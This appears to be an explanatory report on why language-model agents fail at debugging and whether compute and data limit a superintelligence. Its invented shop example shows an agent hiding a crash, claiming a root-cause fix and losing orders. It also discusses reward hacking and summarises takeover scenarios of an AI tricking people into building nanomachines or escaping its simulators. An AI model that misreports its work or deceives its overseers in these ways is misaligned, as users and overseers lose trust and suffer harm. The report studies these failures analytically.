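# Whether compute and data limit what a capable AI can solve, and why current language models fail at engineering tasks

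## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text, including computer code. People now use such models for software engineering: a person describes a fault or a wanted feature in ordinary language, and the model writes the change. This report asks two questions. The first, which is general and partly theoretical, is whether a highly capable AI would still be limited by the computation, data and experiments available to it, or could reason its way past most of those limits. The second is why current models, which write a good deal of working code, fail at debugging (finding and removing the cause of a fault) and at engineering jobs that they must do from a single request. Sometimes they deliver a solution that does not work and describe it as finished.

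The answer to the general question changes how one should interpret the failures. If ability can substitute for data and compute (computational resources), then a lack of either is a weak excuse for a botched repair, and a failure that persists when both are plentiful points to missing ability. But if some answers can come only from measurement or long calculation, even a very able system would fail without enough data or compute. In that case, a failure is little evidence about ability until someone has checked what the system had to work with.

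### A crash that comes and goes

In an invented example, an online shop's server crashes about twice a week, at busy times. The program keeps customers' baskets in a shared table in memory, and once in many thousтand orders, one part of the program deletes a basket just before another part reads it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which part runs first. An engineer gives an AI agent the source code and a one-line request to fix the crash. The agent finds the line where the program stops and adds a check that substitutes an empty basket if the original is missing. It runs the project's tests, which all pass, as they did before the change, because none of them puts the server under load. The agent then reports that it has found and fixed the root cause.

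The crashes do stop. Now, about twice a week, a customer's order vanishes instead, and nobody connects the complaints with the patch.

A *silent miss* is wrong work that an agent submits as complete, with nothing to show that it is wrong. A *fabricated solution* is output that an agent presents as the product of work it did not do, or makes look successful without solving the problem. For example, an agent fabricates a solution if it submits wrong work and claims a successful load test that it never ran. Current models fail in both ways, so the causes are worth separating.

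### Model, harness and agent

The model in this story only turns text into text. The system around it opened the files, ran the tests and returned the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and a *harness* as the surrounding system that determines what context the model receives, which tools it may call, how results are returned and when the run may stop. An *agent* is a model in a harness, acting over many steps. The simplest way to use a model is a single call that returns one answer without using any tools.

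*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the harness's overall aim is to supply, at every step, the context that the task needs and nothing irrelevant or misleading. A harness that cut long files short could hide the part of the program that deletes the baskets, and the model might then reason well about only half the program. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that developers can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal by updating the harness without changing the model. So an agent's failure doesn't by itself show that its model failed.

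Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the *outcome* of a run in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* as the final state of the environment, whatever the agent says about it. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. At the shop, the agent announced a fix, but the outcome was lost orders.

### Three kinds of data, two kinds of compute

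"Data" can mean three things in this debate, and people switch between them. *Training data* is what the model learned from, which here includes a large stock of programs, many with race conditions in them. *Task information* is what someone tells the model about the current task. The agent had the source code but not the crash logs, or the fact that the crashes began when the shop first let the server handle four requests at once. *Experimental feedback* is what the agent can learn by trying things, such as sending a thousand simultaneous orders to a copy of the server.

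A system can have plenty of one of these and too little of another. The agent could not learn what the shop changed in its settings last month from any amount of extra training data. Greater ability can make up for some shortages, though. A strong engineer might spot the unguarded table just by reading the code, while a weaker one would have to make the crash happen first. But if a faulty memory chip had caused the crash, no engineer could have discovered that from the source code. A related term, *sample efficiency*, means how much a learner gets out of each piece of data.

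*Training compute* is the computation used to make the model, before the engineer types anything. *Inference compute* is the computation used when the model works on a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main ways to use more inference compute: sampling many answers, letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, and combining several models or runs. These methods can use as much compute as a small training run. Experiments may also need calendar time. If nobody can trigger the crash on purpose, the agent has to wait for it, however fast the computer is.

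### Capability, and the work of bringing it out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". It doesn't specify which conditions, but the best ones are useful for diagnosing a failure, so *capability* here means what a model can do under the best conditions anyone could give it without further training on the task. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, instructions and set-up.

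Excluding further training is a debatable choice. The reason for it is that a developer could train almost any model to produce this one patch for this one server, and the patch would then not show what the model could do before that training. Safety evaluators often allow some further training because they worry about what a thief or a determined user could do with a model. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures AI systems, includes some in its guidelines on elicitation (METR (2024)). So does Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concedes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance and hence no clear point at which to stop. With or without further training, a measured capability is a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better prompt.

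Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who has the competence to solve a mathematics problem but fails to solve it in her head, then solves it immediately with pen and paper. They name three things that can similarly mask a language model's competence: task demands unrelated to the skill being tested, limits on computation when the model answers, and interference between mechanisms inside the network. Performance can also overstate competence, as when a student does well by cheating.

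### How to score the work

In a *one-shot task*, the solution must be right when first delivered, without outside correction. The agent may run code and revise as much as it likes before delivering it. *Hidden tests* are checks of the finished work that the agent never sees. For the shop, a hidden test could be a script that sends simultaneous orders and then counts the baskets. If the agent can see the tests, it can write a patch that passes them and does nothing else. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

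Models give different answers on different runs, so evaluators count successes over several. *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *pass@k* the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, five attempts give about 67% and ten give about 89%. In practice nobody knows p, and the obvious shortcut of putting the observed success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) therefore uses a different estimate. Run n attempts, count the c successes, and compute the chance that a random draw of k attempts from the n includes a success:

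pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Two successes in ten runs give 78% for k = 5, against 67% by the shortcut.

Pass@k counts a success if any of the k patches works, even if no one can tell which one. This matters a good deal for debugging, because an engineer with five patches and no load test can only pick one at random, which brings the chance of success back to 20%.

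A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, mostly by timing them, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually works much faster than the people did. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, some of which the agent completes every time and others never.

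The figure also depends on which tasks METR chose and whom it timed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, states this explicitly. Someone who has maintained the shop's server for years might immediately suspect the move to four requests at once, while a contractor might need a day. METR's November 2026 revision also changed the set of tasks, adding far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

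### Four explanations and what each predicts

The agent may have hidden the symptom and claimed success for any of four reasons. It may have been unable to do better because it has no working grasp of how two parts of a program can interfere with each other. It may have been able to do better, but its training rewarded work that looked finished, such as a passing test suite with a confident report. It may have had too little compute to trace every use of the table, and so stopped at the first plausible patch. Or it may have lacked information or a suitable set-up, since it had no logs, didn't know about the changed setting and couldn't put the server under load.

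These explanations differ in what they lead one to expect when somebody intervenes.

| Explanation | More attempts | A better harness | The missing facts | A plain statement that the patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | New patches, same failure | Little change | Little change, short of handing over the answer | Another patch that hides the symptom |
| Training rewarded looking finished | Mostly the same shortcut, now and then a sound repair | Helps if it refuses the report until a load test passes | Little change, as the agent neglected what it already had | Clear improvement with no new facts |
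| Too little compute | Success climbs with the number of attempts | Helps as far as it wastes less of the budget | Some help, because they shorten the search | Helps only through the extra computation it sets off |
| Missing information or poor set-up | The same gap every time | Large gain if tools were the trouble | Large gain if facts were the trouble | Another guess |

The entries are expectations, and each intervention needs some care. The value of more attempts depends on whether the chance of success is small or practically nil, a distinction that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes in its definition of capability. A hundred attempts almost guarantee a success if the chance is 5% per attempt, but give only about a 1% chance of one if it is one in ten thousand. Even a hundred failures in a hundred attempts may not show that the model is incapable. Anthropic warns that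 with leading models such a result most often means the task is broken. In the shop's case, the load test could be rejecting the correct patch as well, which can be checked by running the test on a repair known to work.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, formalizes the idea of supplying the missing facts. It compares a model's chance of success when it is given nothing extra, the correct prerequisites, or false ones. In our example, the engineer could say nothing, say that the crashes began with the change to four requests at once, or wrongly blame the database. If the true statement raised success from 10% to 70%, missing information caused most of the failures. The result means less if the hint gives away the answer, because a model told to "put a lock on the basket table" shows very little by doing so.

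Who is to blame for a missing fact is also debatable. METR sorts failures by whether an easy, general fix exists. It calls ignorance of facts such as the current date "spurious", since one line in every prompt would fix it, but counts a lack of facts specific to one task as a "real" limitation. That seems harsh if nobody told the agent about the changed setting and it had no way to look, but fair if the setting was in a file the agent never opened. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not tested by experiment.

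Telling the agent that its patch is wrong is a less clean intervention than it looks, because the message gives the agent information by ruling out that patch. An engineer who repeats the message until a good patch arrives is running pass@k with herself as the checker. A fairer trial would give a second agent the same extra budget without the message, and tell a third agent that its correct patch is wrong. If the third agent discards the correct patch, the first agent's apparent recovery may have been mere compliance.

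Several of the explanations can be true at once, and they can then hide one another. Suppose an agent lacks both the logs it needs and the compute budget to read them. With only the logs, it runs out of budget halfway through, and with only the budget, it searches longer in the wrong place. An experimenter who tried each remedy separately would see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the agent lacked the ability. A habit of stopping early can similarly hide the benefit of more compute, because the agent leaves a larger budget unused until somebody changes the habit.

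## The argument that a capable mind could learn much from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks ability can substitute for data far more than most people suppose. He made the case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Each second, one star either brightens or dims, which gives astronomers one binary digit, or *bit*. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte, and they receive no more for ten years.

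The humans in the story, who stand for an AI, work out that the bits form a grid, which may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To avoid fooling themselves, they show only the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the data, and test the students' theories on the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and contradict its main rival. The humans have to make a major revision after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens, standing for us, who are running this Earth as a simulation. The humans think far faster than the aliens, and eventually trick them and escape.

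Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of what he observed. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the machine would be actively considering it.

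One early commenter objected that the people in the story bring a lifetime of rich experience to their half megabyte, so they are hardly learning from little data. That is a fair criticism of the story, but the argument behind it doesn't need the plot. It has four premises:

1. Each bit of an observation can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, and this ceiling lies far above what people achieve.
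2. The laws of physics are short when someone writes them as mathematics or as a program.
3. A reasoner that gives short hypotheses a head start can therefore reach the true laws with a modest amount of evidence.
4. The laws resemble one another, so knowing some of them narrows the choice of the next.

### Counting in bits

Suppose 2^n hypotheses are equally likely at first. A yes-or-no observation is most useful when half of them predict yes and half predict no, because either answer then eliminates half. After n such observations, one hypothesis remains, so n bits of evidence can at best single out one of the 2^n hypotheses.

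In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky applies this to a pool of 100 million hypotheses. Evidence worth k bits multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis against each rival by 2^k. With N hypotheses in the pool, its probability becomes

P = 2^k / (2^k + N − 1).

For N = 100 million, 26 bits of evidence make the right hypothesis 40% likely, 27 bits make it 57% likely, and 34 bits make it more than 99% likely. A scientist therefore needs 27 bits to make the right hypothesis more likely than not, but only seven more to be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein, who said that if the 1919 eclipse observations went against him, he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that if Einstein had enough evidence to find the equations at all, he probably had enough to be confident in them. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the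 comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein may have been a lucky draw. Hanson's objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it makes Einstein a weaker example.

A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million. The useful amount is far smaller, because neighbouring pixels are nearly alike and so are successive frames. Yudkowsky himself says that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

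### A head start for short programs

The argument relies on some hypotheses being more likely than others at the start. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction, treats every hypothesis as a computer program that outputs predicted observations. A program L bits long has a starting weight, or *prior*, of 2^−L, so each additional bit halves its weight. Programs that contradict the observations drop out, and the others keep their relative weights.

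A theory that takes a kilobyte to write down, or about 8,000 bits, starts with a weight of 2^−8000. Correctly predicting 8,000 bits of data offsets that low starting weight, and a few frames might contain that much data.

The same rule creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because if two programs predict exactly the same frames, the frames cannot change the ratio between their weights. If general relativity takes ten more bits to state than Newton's theory, it stays about a thousand times less probable until some observation distinguishes the two. If it takes 500 more bits, it stays about 10^150 times less probable, and it would be a stretch to say that the machine was actively considering it. In a looser sense, the machine considers general relativity before it sees any frames, since Solomonoff induction includes every program from the beginning.

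### What Einstein had to go on

*Einstein's Speed* (2008), which Yudkowsky published a day before the story, describes a way to do better than simply preferring short programs. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used hardly any data about gravity. Einstein thought that nobody inside a closed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and he rebuilt mechanics around that idea so that it agreed with the known laws of electricity and light. He then extended the idea to acceleration. Since a body's weight is always exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed, gravity might be a kind of inertia, with planets following the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. He looked for the simplest equations with these properties, and they predicted the slow drift of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

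In terms of probability, Einstein had a prior over the *character* of physical laws, which he had learned from the laws he already knew. Yudkowsky also anticipates the objection that many makeshift theories would fit Mercury's orbit just as well. He imagines physicists on another Earth who patch Newton's theory repeatedly, arrive at Einstein's equations decades late, and then insist that nobody could have guessed them from Mercury's orbit alone.

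Einstein was less reliable than this suggests. His 1911 prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight was only half the correct value, so a good eclipse photograph before 1915 would have counted against him. Yudkowsky warns that we remember the armchair reasoners who found the right answer first and forget the others. He also insists that Einstein was still working from data, which limits how far the example supports the argument about the webcam. Einstein could learn what physical laws are like from Maxwell's equations for light and more than two centuries of mechanics, while a machine that has seen only three frames of an apple has no other laws to learn from.

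### Many theories fit the same frames

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal takes the claim to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after seeing three frames, and general relativity a fairly high probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the machine merely invents the equations while playing with mathematics. But a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's law by chance, and titotal thinks Yudkowsky's wording implies a deduction.

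titotal agrees that the first few images rule out enormous numbers of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns on its skin shift more near the centre than at the edges, and from this a machine could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that things can speed up. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the machine could have predicted nearly all of frame 21 from the first 20.

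Even constant acceleration takes more than three frames to confirm. Three positions give two speeds and one change of speed, and only a fourth frame can show whether the next change is the same. A wiki summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* (2012) makes a milder claim, that a huge team of experts deduces something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. But two frames of a fall give only one speed, so they can't show a change of speed.

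The frames also don't show what causes the acceleration. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or things could speed up downwards unless something holds them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body some 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in view. Some of titotal's readers answered that any intelligent machine would imagine a world beyond the edges of the picture. They added that a force which weakens with the square of the distance is a natural guess in three dimensions, because a pull that spreads evenly over a sphere thins out as the sphere's area grows. titotal agreed that the guess was worth considering, but asked what in the frames showed that the force varied with distance at all.

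A second apple would make it harder to infer that objects attract each other. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, each would move little more than a nanometre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an error in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. For a machine that knew nothing about the Earth, seeing two apples fall side by side without approaching each other would be evidence against mutual attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

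titotal's essay also contains a trap. It invites readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and reveals at the end that both are computer graphics. The software that made them includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

### The size of the effect

General relativity predicts that a clock runs faster the higher it stands. For a small height difference h, the fractional change in its rate is

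δf/f ≈ gh/c²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c the speed of light. For one metre, this is 9.8 / (3 × 10⁸)², or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The corrections to the apple's own motion that depend on its speed are about as small. They are of the order of v²/c², and after a fall of h the apple has v² = 2gh.

Suppose that a camera films the whole metre with 1,000 rows of pixels, so that each row covers a millimetre. The correction shifts the apple by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is less than a tenth of the width of a proton and about nine trillion times smaller than a pixel. Software that located the apple to a hundredth of a pixel would still need to be about 90 billion times more precise. Averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of frames, so closing the gap would take about 8 × 10^21 frames, or about nine trillion years of film at 30 frames per second, and would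 work only if every error were random. Three consecutive frames from the start of the fall cover only about two centimetres, and over that distance the shift is nearly fifty times smaller.

Dimopoulos, Graham and colleagues (2008), in *Testing General Relativity with Atom Interferometry*, put a larger correction at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of Newtonian gravity. It would still move the apple by less than a nanometre, and at a single height it looks just like a slightly different value of g. An experimenter has to compare heights to detect it, which reduces the measurable part to about 10⁻¹⁵ over ten metres. To measure this, they proposed a ten-metre vacuum tower with lasers and clouds of about ten million very cold rubidium atoms. The experimenters would vary the launch speed and timing, which someone watching a video cannot do, to separate the relativistic terms from everything else.

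Sufficiently precise clocks can detect gravity's effect on time within a very small space. *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (Zheng, Dolde and colleagues, 2022) compared five groups of strontium atoms stacked over one centimetre. It measured a change in clock rate of 12.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per centimetre, against a predicted 10.9 × 10⁻¹⁹, with a systematic uncertainty of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. *Resolving the gravitational redshift within a millimeter atomic sample* (2021) found the effect inside a single millimetre-long sample of about 100,000 atoms, after measurements spread over ten days. Evidence for relativity is therefore present in any centimetre of space near the ground, but a webcam doesn't record it.

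The frames can't show the historical evidence for general relativity either. Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allows (titotal gives 38), and an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. The Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could see only during an eclipse. The frames therefore give the machine no reason to prefer general relativity to Newton's theory, and titotal is right that it couldn't *know* from them that general relativity is true, but whether it would *consider* the theory depends on the starting weights.

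### Is relativity the shorter program?

One reader challenged titotal on this point, arguing that falling apples fit Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, so any preference for Newton's has to come from the prior. It isn't obvious that Newton's theory deserves a higher prior, since it may look simpler only to people who grew up with flat geometry. Einstein's field equations take up less than a line in the right notation, and a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones might find the two theories about equally short.

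titotal answered that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, needs no curved spacetime and is much easier to compute. Anyone who had to program a falling apple would skip both theories and write in a constant downward pull. The reader replied that this confused programs that run fast with programs that are short. Solomonoff induction penalises only length, so a program that took longer than the age of the universe to draw one frame would keep its full weight. titotal then conceded part of the point. To somebody who knows what Einstein knew about light, general relativity is arguably the simplest theory that covers all the facts, but a machine with three pictures has no such facts to unify. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim itself.

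On the frames alone, titotal seems to have the better case. The winning program has to reproduce the pixels, so it must describe a camera, some light and an apple as well as a law of motion, and a constant downward pull would explain the motion in those frames as well as Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity would. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters the length by at most a fixed amount, which enough data will eventually outweigh, but the frames contain no data that separate Newton from Einstein, so they can't outweigh the effect of the language on that choice.

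Some readers countered that very few sets of laws may produce apples, grass and people who build cameras, and that a purely Newtonian world may not be among them. The machine could then favour physics like ours because the picture exists. titotal's computer-generated apple only partly answers this, since somebody still had to build the computer. But to use this argument, the machine must work out which laws lead to apples by simulating whole universes. Yudkowsky describes the ideal as using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those that contain the observation. The argument therefore depends largely on unlimited compute. No finite computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and there are about 10^301 programs of just a thousand bits.

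### Inferences take steps

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) grants, for the sake of argument, that three images might contain enough information to discover gravity. But its pseudonymous author, who reports having done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, doubts that any superintelligence would manage it. The essay distinguishes the *maximum inference*, everything that follows from the data, from what a system can infer in the time it has. For example, a map contains enough information to determine the shortest route through 200 cities. Trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe, though cleverer methods are much faster.

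Inferences also build on one another. A child can't learn to raise numbers to powers before learning to multiply, and a machine would have to learn about light, objects and motion before it could infer gravity from a picture. The author argues that even a very clever system could skip a step only if it already had the knowledge or the step was never necessary. A learner's built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses, which researchers call its *inductive bias*, counts as knowledge too, and it has to come from somewhere. In people, much of it came from evolution.

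The argument is informal, and the author admits that nobody knows how many steps the discovery would take or exactly what "slow" means. One reader pointed out that human DNA amounts to less than a gigabyte, so whatever gives children their head start must be fairly compact. The author largely accepted this. Another suggested that a superintelligence could consider millions of hypotheses at once, while a person considers one or two. The author replied that it would still have to construct each of them. A third cited AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go to a superhuman level from the rules alone. But AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, which the author counts as a great deal of processing. None of this limits how intelligent a mind can be, as the author says, but it does suggest that getting from very little knowledge to a lot takes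 time, even for a mind that wastes nothing.

### A machine that doesn't start from nothing

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is sound, and he is probably right that people leave much of their evidence unused. But a high theoretical limit on learning from data does not show how close a physical machine could get to it. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently. The laws of physics are short, but this helps less than it seems to when a hypothesis must also describe the scene in front of the camera. The resemblance between laws helps only a reasoner that already knows some of them. The apple claim may still be true of a reasoner with unlimited compute, provided that "consider" means only giving the theory some weight.

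*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* also objects that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a contradiction, and compares asking about one to asking what the number three ate for breakfast. General relativity appears many times in the training data of today's language models, so they don't need to infer it from an apple. For them, the more important question is how much information they need about a task beyond what they already know.

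An agent that saw only the online shop's code could list a change in the number of simultaneous requests as a possible trigger of the crash, much as Yudkowsky's machine lists relativity as a possibility. But it would have to see the shop's settings to confirm that trigger.

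## The argument that computation and experiments limit any intelligence

Many of Yudkowsky's critics expect a superintelligence to face limits even if it has everything humanity has written down, rather than only the sight of a falling apple. Some calculations need more computation than any computer could perform, and certain systems magnify small errors so fast that nobody can predict them for long. Some facts have never been recorded, so someone has to observe or experiment to learn them. The two sides have mostly argued about molecular machines, which Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could design correctly on the first try.

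### What an exact calculation costs

Physicists have known the equations that govern atoms for about a century, but the equations are hard to solve exactly for many particles. Quantum mechanics describes a particle with two possible states, up and down, using one number for each state, which determines the chance of finding the particle in that state. Two such particles have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), and because the particles can be correlated, each joint state needs its own number. Three particles need eight numbers, and n particles need 2^n, which is about 10^30 for 100 particles.

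At 16 bytes per number, describing 30 particles takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good laptop. Describing 50 particles takes 18 million gigabytes. Even a small protein has thousands of electrons, and each electron can be in far more than two places.

Chemists therefore approximate. Their most popular method, *density functional theory*, tracks how densely the electrons fill each point in space and ignores most of the detail about their joint arrangement. Its cost typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while some more accurate methods grow with the seventh power. These differences determine how much a bigger computer helps:

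| How cost grows with size n | What a million times more computing power buys |
|---|---|
| n³ | A system 100 times larger |
| n⁷ | A system about 7 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 more particles |

Methods that need less computation leave out some of the physics. The simplest forms of density functional theory miss most of the van der Waals force, the weak attraction between molecules that aren't chemically bonded, which matters a great deal in molecule-sized machines. Chemists add corrections tuned partly against measurements. They can trust the results for molecules similar to those already checked, but have less reason to trust them for anything new.

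How much computational difficulty limits a superintelligence depends on what it needs to calculate. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, argued that chemistry is still hard to compute although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, and that greater intelligence would bring similarly small gains. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that proofs of hardness usually concern the exact best answer to the worst possible version of a problem. In practice, people can often drop those requirements. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a textbook hard problem, yet mathematicians have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. People can also change the task, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor for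 a robot with poor vision to follow.

One reader in the forum discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* thought this went too far. The reader argued that theoretical hardness is a decent guide to practical hardness, since sorting a list is easy in both theory and practice and simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. The guide is especially good if one asks how hard it is to *approximate* a *typical* case. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't simulate quantum mechanics efficiently, and a quantum computer could avoid the exponential growth in computation for many systems. The exponential figure also doesn't show how much accuracy a particular design needs.

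### Errors that grow

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force and position in nature at one instant and could calculate the entire future from them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. They wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is

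δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, such as the difference between rain and sunshine. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the length of a useful forecast:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring ten times more precisely replaces δ₀ with δ₀/10, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to T. The gain is the same however precise the measurements already were. If the error doubles every day, each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 days. Forecasting 30 days further ahead would then require measurements about a billion times more precise.

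Measurements also can't be improved indefinitely. Only seven tenfold steps separate a millimetre from the width of an atom, and in this example they would extend the forecast by 23 days. At around that scale, quantum uncertainty starts to limit precision. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of real weather simulations at about ten days, after which the historical averages for the place are more accurate. Better measurement alone wouldn't be enough, because rounding in the computer, flaws in the equations and outside disturbances all add errors that grow in the same way.

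Some statistics of a chaotic system can still be predicted. A forecaster can't say whether it will rain on a certain day next spring, but can say roughly how wet the spring will be. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than we can. But in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably, or depend on exactly how the system started. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that this is a guess, because single neurons can behave chaotically but nobody knows how much that chaos affects the brain as a whole.

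Chaos is also a smaller obstacle to control than to prediction. A cyclist can't forecast the gusts over the next mile, but she stays upright by correcting for each one as it comes. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. But this kind of control requires continued observation, which a designer who has to get everything right in advance doesn't have.

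### Facts that thinking cannot supply

The head of a company that is trying to build machines out of molecules gave the following example in a long argument beneath another of titotal's essays. Suppose a man holds up some fingers behind his back. Ten thousand of the world's best scientists and engineers have a billion years to work out how many, but they may not look, and they get one guess.

The billion years barely help, because nothing the team knows indicates whether the man is holding out three fingers or four. The scientists might reason that people seldom choose zero, but they can get no further, like the agent that can't open the online shop's settings.

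Molecules differ from fingers in that, if the known laws of physics determine what a molecule does, someone with enough computing power could in principle calculate it. Much of what designers don't know about molecular machines is therefore unknown only because the calculation would take too much computing power. A clever approximation could supply the answer, if designers had some reason to trust it. But no calculation from general laws could reveal an impurity in a laboratory's particular bottle of chemicals.

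### Building a nanomachine at the first try

A *nanomachine* is a machine with molecule-sized parts. Living cells are full of them, and one that can build copies of itself is called self-replicating. In 2008 Yudkowsky described how a superintelligence with only an internet connection might get nanomachines. It would work out which proteins fold into the parts it needs and email the DNA sequences to companies that make DNA to order. It would then pay somebody to mix the vials, or trick them into doing it. The proteins would form a crude device that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker, and builds better devices.

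The essay *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that even a mind that can learn from very little data needs some. Nobody has measured how the parts of a new, non-biological nanomachine would interact with each other and their surroundings, so the designer would need first-rate laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed.

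The essay's author considers four ways around this:

- Engineers often build a new circuit board that works the first time. But they assemble it from chips whose behaviour others have measured thoroughly, and there is no such stock of parts for nanomachines.
- The AI could simulate everything, since the relevant laws are known. But exact simulation is out of reach, and the usual shortcuts need experiments to justify them.
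- The AI could adapt living cells, which already copy themselves. It would still have to make them communicate, run software and connect to the internet, which would take a great deal of research.
- The AI could hide its experiments inside harmless-looking projects. But experiments that don't involve nanomachines reveal little about nanomachines.

The author concludes that people could choose to delay such machines by years, but adds that automated factories, better robots or quantum computers might eventually change this.

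A reply that appears to be from Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. He had claimed only that it could pick out special proteins that fold predictably. Then DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near a general intelligence, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins. He argues that anyone using the essay's reasoning would have called AlphaFold impossible.

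AlphaFold is good evidence that a useful question can be easier to answer than the computation required for exact simulation suggests. A protein may take a millisecond to fold, while a quantum simulation advances by about a femtosecond at a time, so simulating one fold would need 10^12 steps, each requiring an enormous amount of computation. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without simulating the folding, but it learned to do this from a large public database of protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades. Nobody has a comparable database for non-biological nanomachines. According to the essay, proteins are chains of a few simple building blocks, and knowing a protein's shape is still a long way from knowing what it does.

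### The argument with the nanotechnologist

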